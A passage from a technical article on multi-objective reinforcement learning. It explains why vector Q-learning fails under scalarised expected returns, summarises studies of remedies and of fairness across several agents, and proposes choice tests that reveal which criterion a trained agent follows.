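Vector Q-learning, which stores average return vectors and applies W to them, also fails for SER, but for a different reason. SER averages over everything that could happen from the start of the episode, while a Q-value averages only over what can still happen.

In the smallest example, a coin is tossed before the agent makes its only choice. After heads, the agent can choose (9, 1) or (4, 4), and after tails, (1, 9) or (4, 4). The aggregator is the Nash product, so (4, 4) scores 16 and the alternative scores 9 after either result. The agent therefore always takes (4, 4), and its average return is (4, 4). Taking (9, 1) after heads and (1, 9) after tails would have given an average of (5, 5), which is higher on both objectives. Choosing the higher-scoring option after each result can therefore produce a policy that is worse on every objective under SER.

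The error also spreads to earlier decisions. Suppose the agent could decline the toss and take a sure (4.5, 4.5). Its Q-value for the toss is (4, 4), because it will choose (4, 4) afterwards, so it declines, although under SER it should accept.

In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of failure occurs. In their task, a spaceship flies to another planet and back. For each leg it can fly directly, fly indirectly or teleport, and these options differ in speed and risk. The aim is to find the fastest plan that succeeds at least 88 per cent of the time. The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly.

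Vector Q-learning found that plan in 1 of 20 runs. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to remove noise from the estimates, all 20 runs settled on the reverse plan, flying out indirectly and back directly. Once the agent has reached the other planet, flying back directly is safe enough considered alone, and the agent doesn't take into account the 10 per cent of direct outward flights that never arrived. It therefore always returns directly, which leaves the slower outward route as the only way to meet the target.

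They tried three remedies:

- *Changing the rewards.* A penalty for every failed flight led to the best plan in all 20 runs. Adding one more stage to the outward journey made the method fail again.
- *Adding statistics about other episodes.* The agent combines the expected return from its current situation with the average return in episodes that never reach that situation. This also worked in all 20 runs, but failed on a variant in which a different plan was best, because exploratory moves distorted the statistics.
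- *Choosing a complete plan in advance.* This found the best plan in all but one run across every variant. However, the number of plans is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of situations. That makes 9 plans here, but about 3.5 billion with three actions and 20 situations.

The coin example shows why statistics about other episodes can help. Suppose the agent takes (4, 4) after tails. If it takes (9, 1) after heads, its average is (6.5, 2.5), with a product of 16.25, slightly more than the 16 it gets from taking (4, 4) both times. After that switch, taking (1, 9) after tails brings the average to (5, 5), with a product of 25. Epstein and Segal's planner, who remembers the branch that did not happen, reasons in much the same way.

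Noise is a separate problem for non-linear aggregators. A small error in a Q-value can cause only a small loss with a weighted sum, but with a threshold, a slight overestimate can make a failing action look acceptable and cause a very large loss. A logarithm is less abrupt but has a similar weakness near zero, where confusing a return of 0.01 with 0.02 changes the score as much as confusing 5 with 10.

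Ding and colleagues suggest using methods that adjust a whole policy at once, such as policy gradients, because these do not choose each action from local estimates. Their negative results therefore apply to one popular family of algorithms and do not show that SER itself is hard to optimise.

### Several agents

*Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) extends ESR to teams. In one example, two agents can secure (5, 5) together or randomise between (11, 0) and (0, 11). With the product as aggregator, the random policy scores higher under SER, by 30.25 to 25.

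But the random policy requires the agents to share a coin toss. If each agent tosses its own coin, they sometimes reach the game's other outcomes, (1, 1) and (5, 5), and the averages fall to (4.25, 4.25), with a product of about 18. A team that cannot coordinate its randomness may be unable to carry out the policy that is best under SER.

Teams face a different problem under ESR, because each agent needs the whole team's returns so far but usually observes only its own. The main algorithm, a decentralised version of EUPG, gives every agent the team's total. In another version, agents send their own returns to teammates within range, and each agent adds up the latest figures it has. In a resource-gathering task with two agents and three objectives, this version did somewhat worse than the one with full information and better than agents with no record of past returns.

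In a delivery task, three agents had nine deliveries to divide among three types of household. An even split, (3, 3, 3), has a product of 27, and the next best, (4, 3, 2), has 24. The trained agents averaged 25 after discounting, and Chouaki and colleagues conclude from this that the allocations must have been fair. A score of 25 in a single episode would require an even split, but an average of 25 could also come from an even split in one episode out of three and (4, 3, 2) in the others.

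The choice of the product raises a larger doubt. Chouaki and colleagues want reliable results every time, as when power plants must supply every district of a city each day. But the expected product is risk-seeking about the overall level and ranks option D above option A, so agents trained on it would accept a city-wide shortage every other day in exchange for plentiful supply on the days between. The log-sum would rank sure results in the same order but would rank the steady supply above the alternating one.

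### A test with three options

An agent's criterion depends on both its aggregator and its algorithm, so the designer's stated formula does not reliably predict its behaviour. A designer can learn more by having the trained agent choose between options B, C and D in pairs, with the coin landing after each choice.

| Criterion | B or C? | C or D? |
|---|---|---|
| SER with the log-sum, SFELLA or geometric mean | C | Tie |
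| ESR with the log-sum or SFELLA | Tie | Tie |
| ESR with the geometric mean, Nash product or minimum | Tie | D |
| ESR with the log of the total | Tie | C |
| Mixture of fair chances and balanced results | C | D |

A plain sum also ties in both columns, so the designer should include option A as a check. An agent with the log-sum prefers A to the other three options, while an agent with a plain sum doesn't. Option A also distinguishes the geometric mean, which ranks A equal to D, from the product, which ranks A below D.

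Agents choose unpredictably between tied options, and noise in their estimates can make a tie look like a preference. One test is to add a small bonus to both returns of one option, and then to both returns of the other. If the agent chooses the option with the bonus each time, the two are tied or nearly so. The size of the bonus needed to make the agent switch measures how strong a preference is. Under SER with the geometric mean, B needs about 1.4 extra on each objective to match C. Under ESR with the same aggregator, B needs no bonus to match C, and C needs about 1.4 extra on each objective to match D.

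The designer should then change the timing, because vector Q-learning looks like SER when the coin is tossed after the choice. In one run, the agent chooses between C and a sure (4, 4) before the toss. In a separate run, the coin is tossed first, and the agent either keeps the result, (9, 1) or (1, 9), or exchanges it for (4, 4). Agents that use the geometric mean should choose as follows.

| Agent | Choice before the toss | Choice after the toss |
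|---|---|---|
| Follows ESR | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Follows SER from the start of the episode | C | Keeps the result |
| Uses vector Q-learning | C | (4, 4) |
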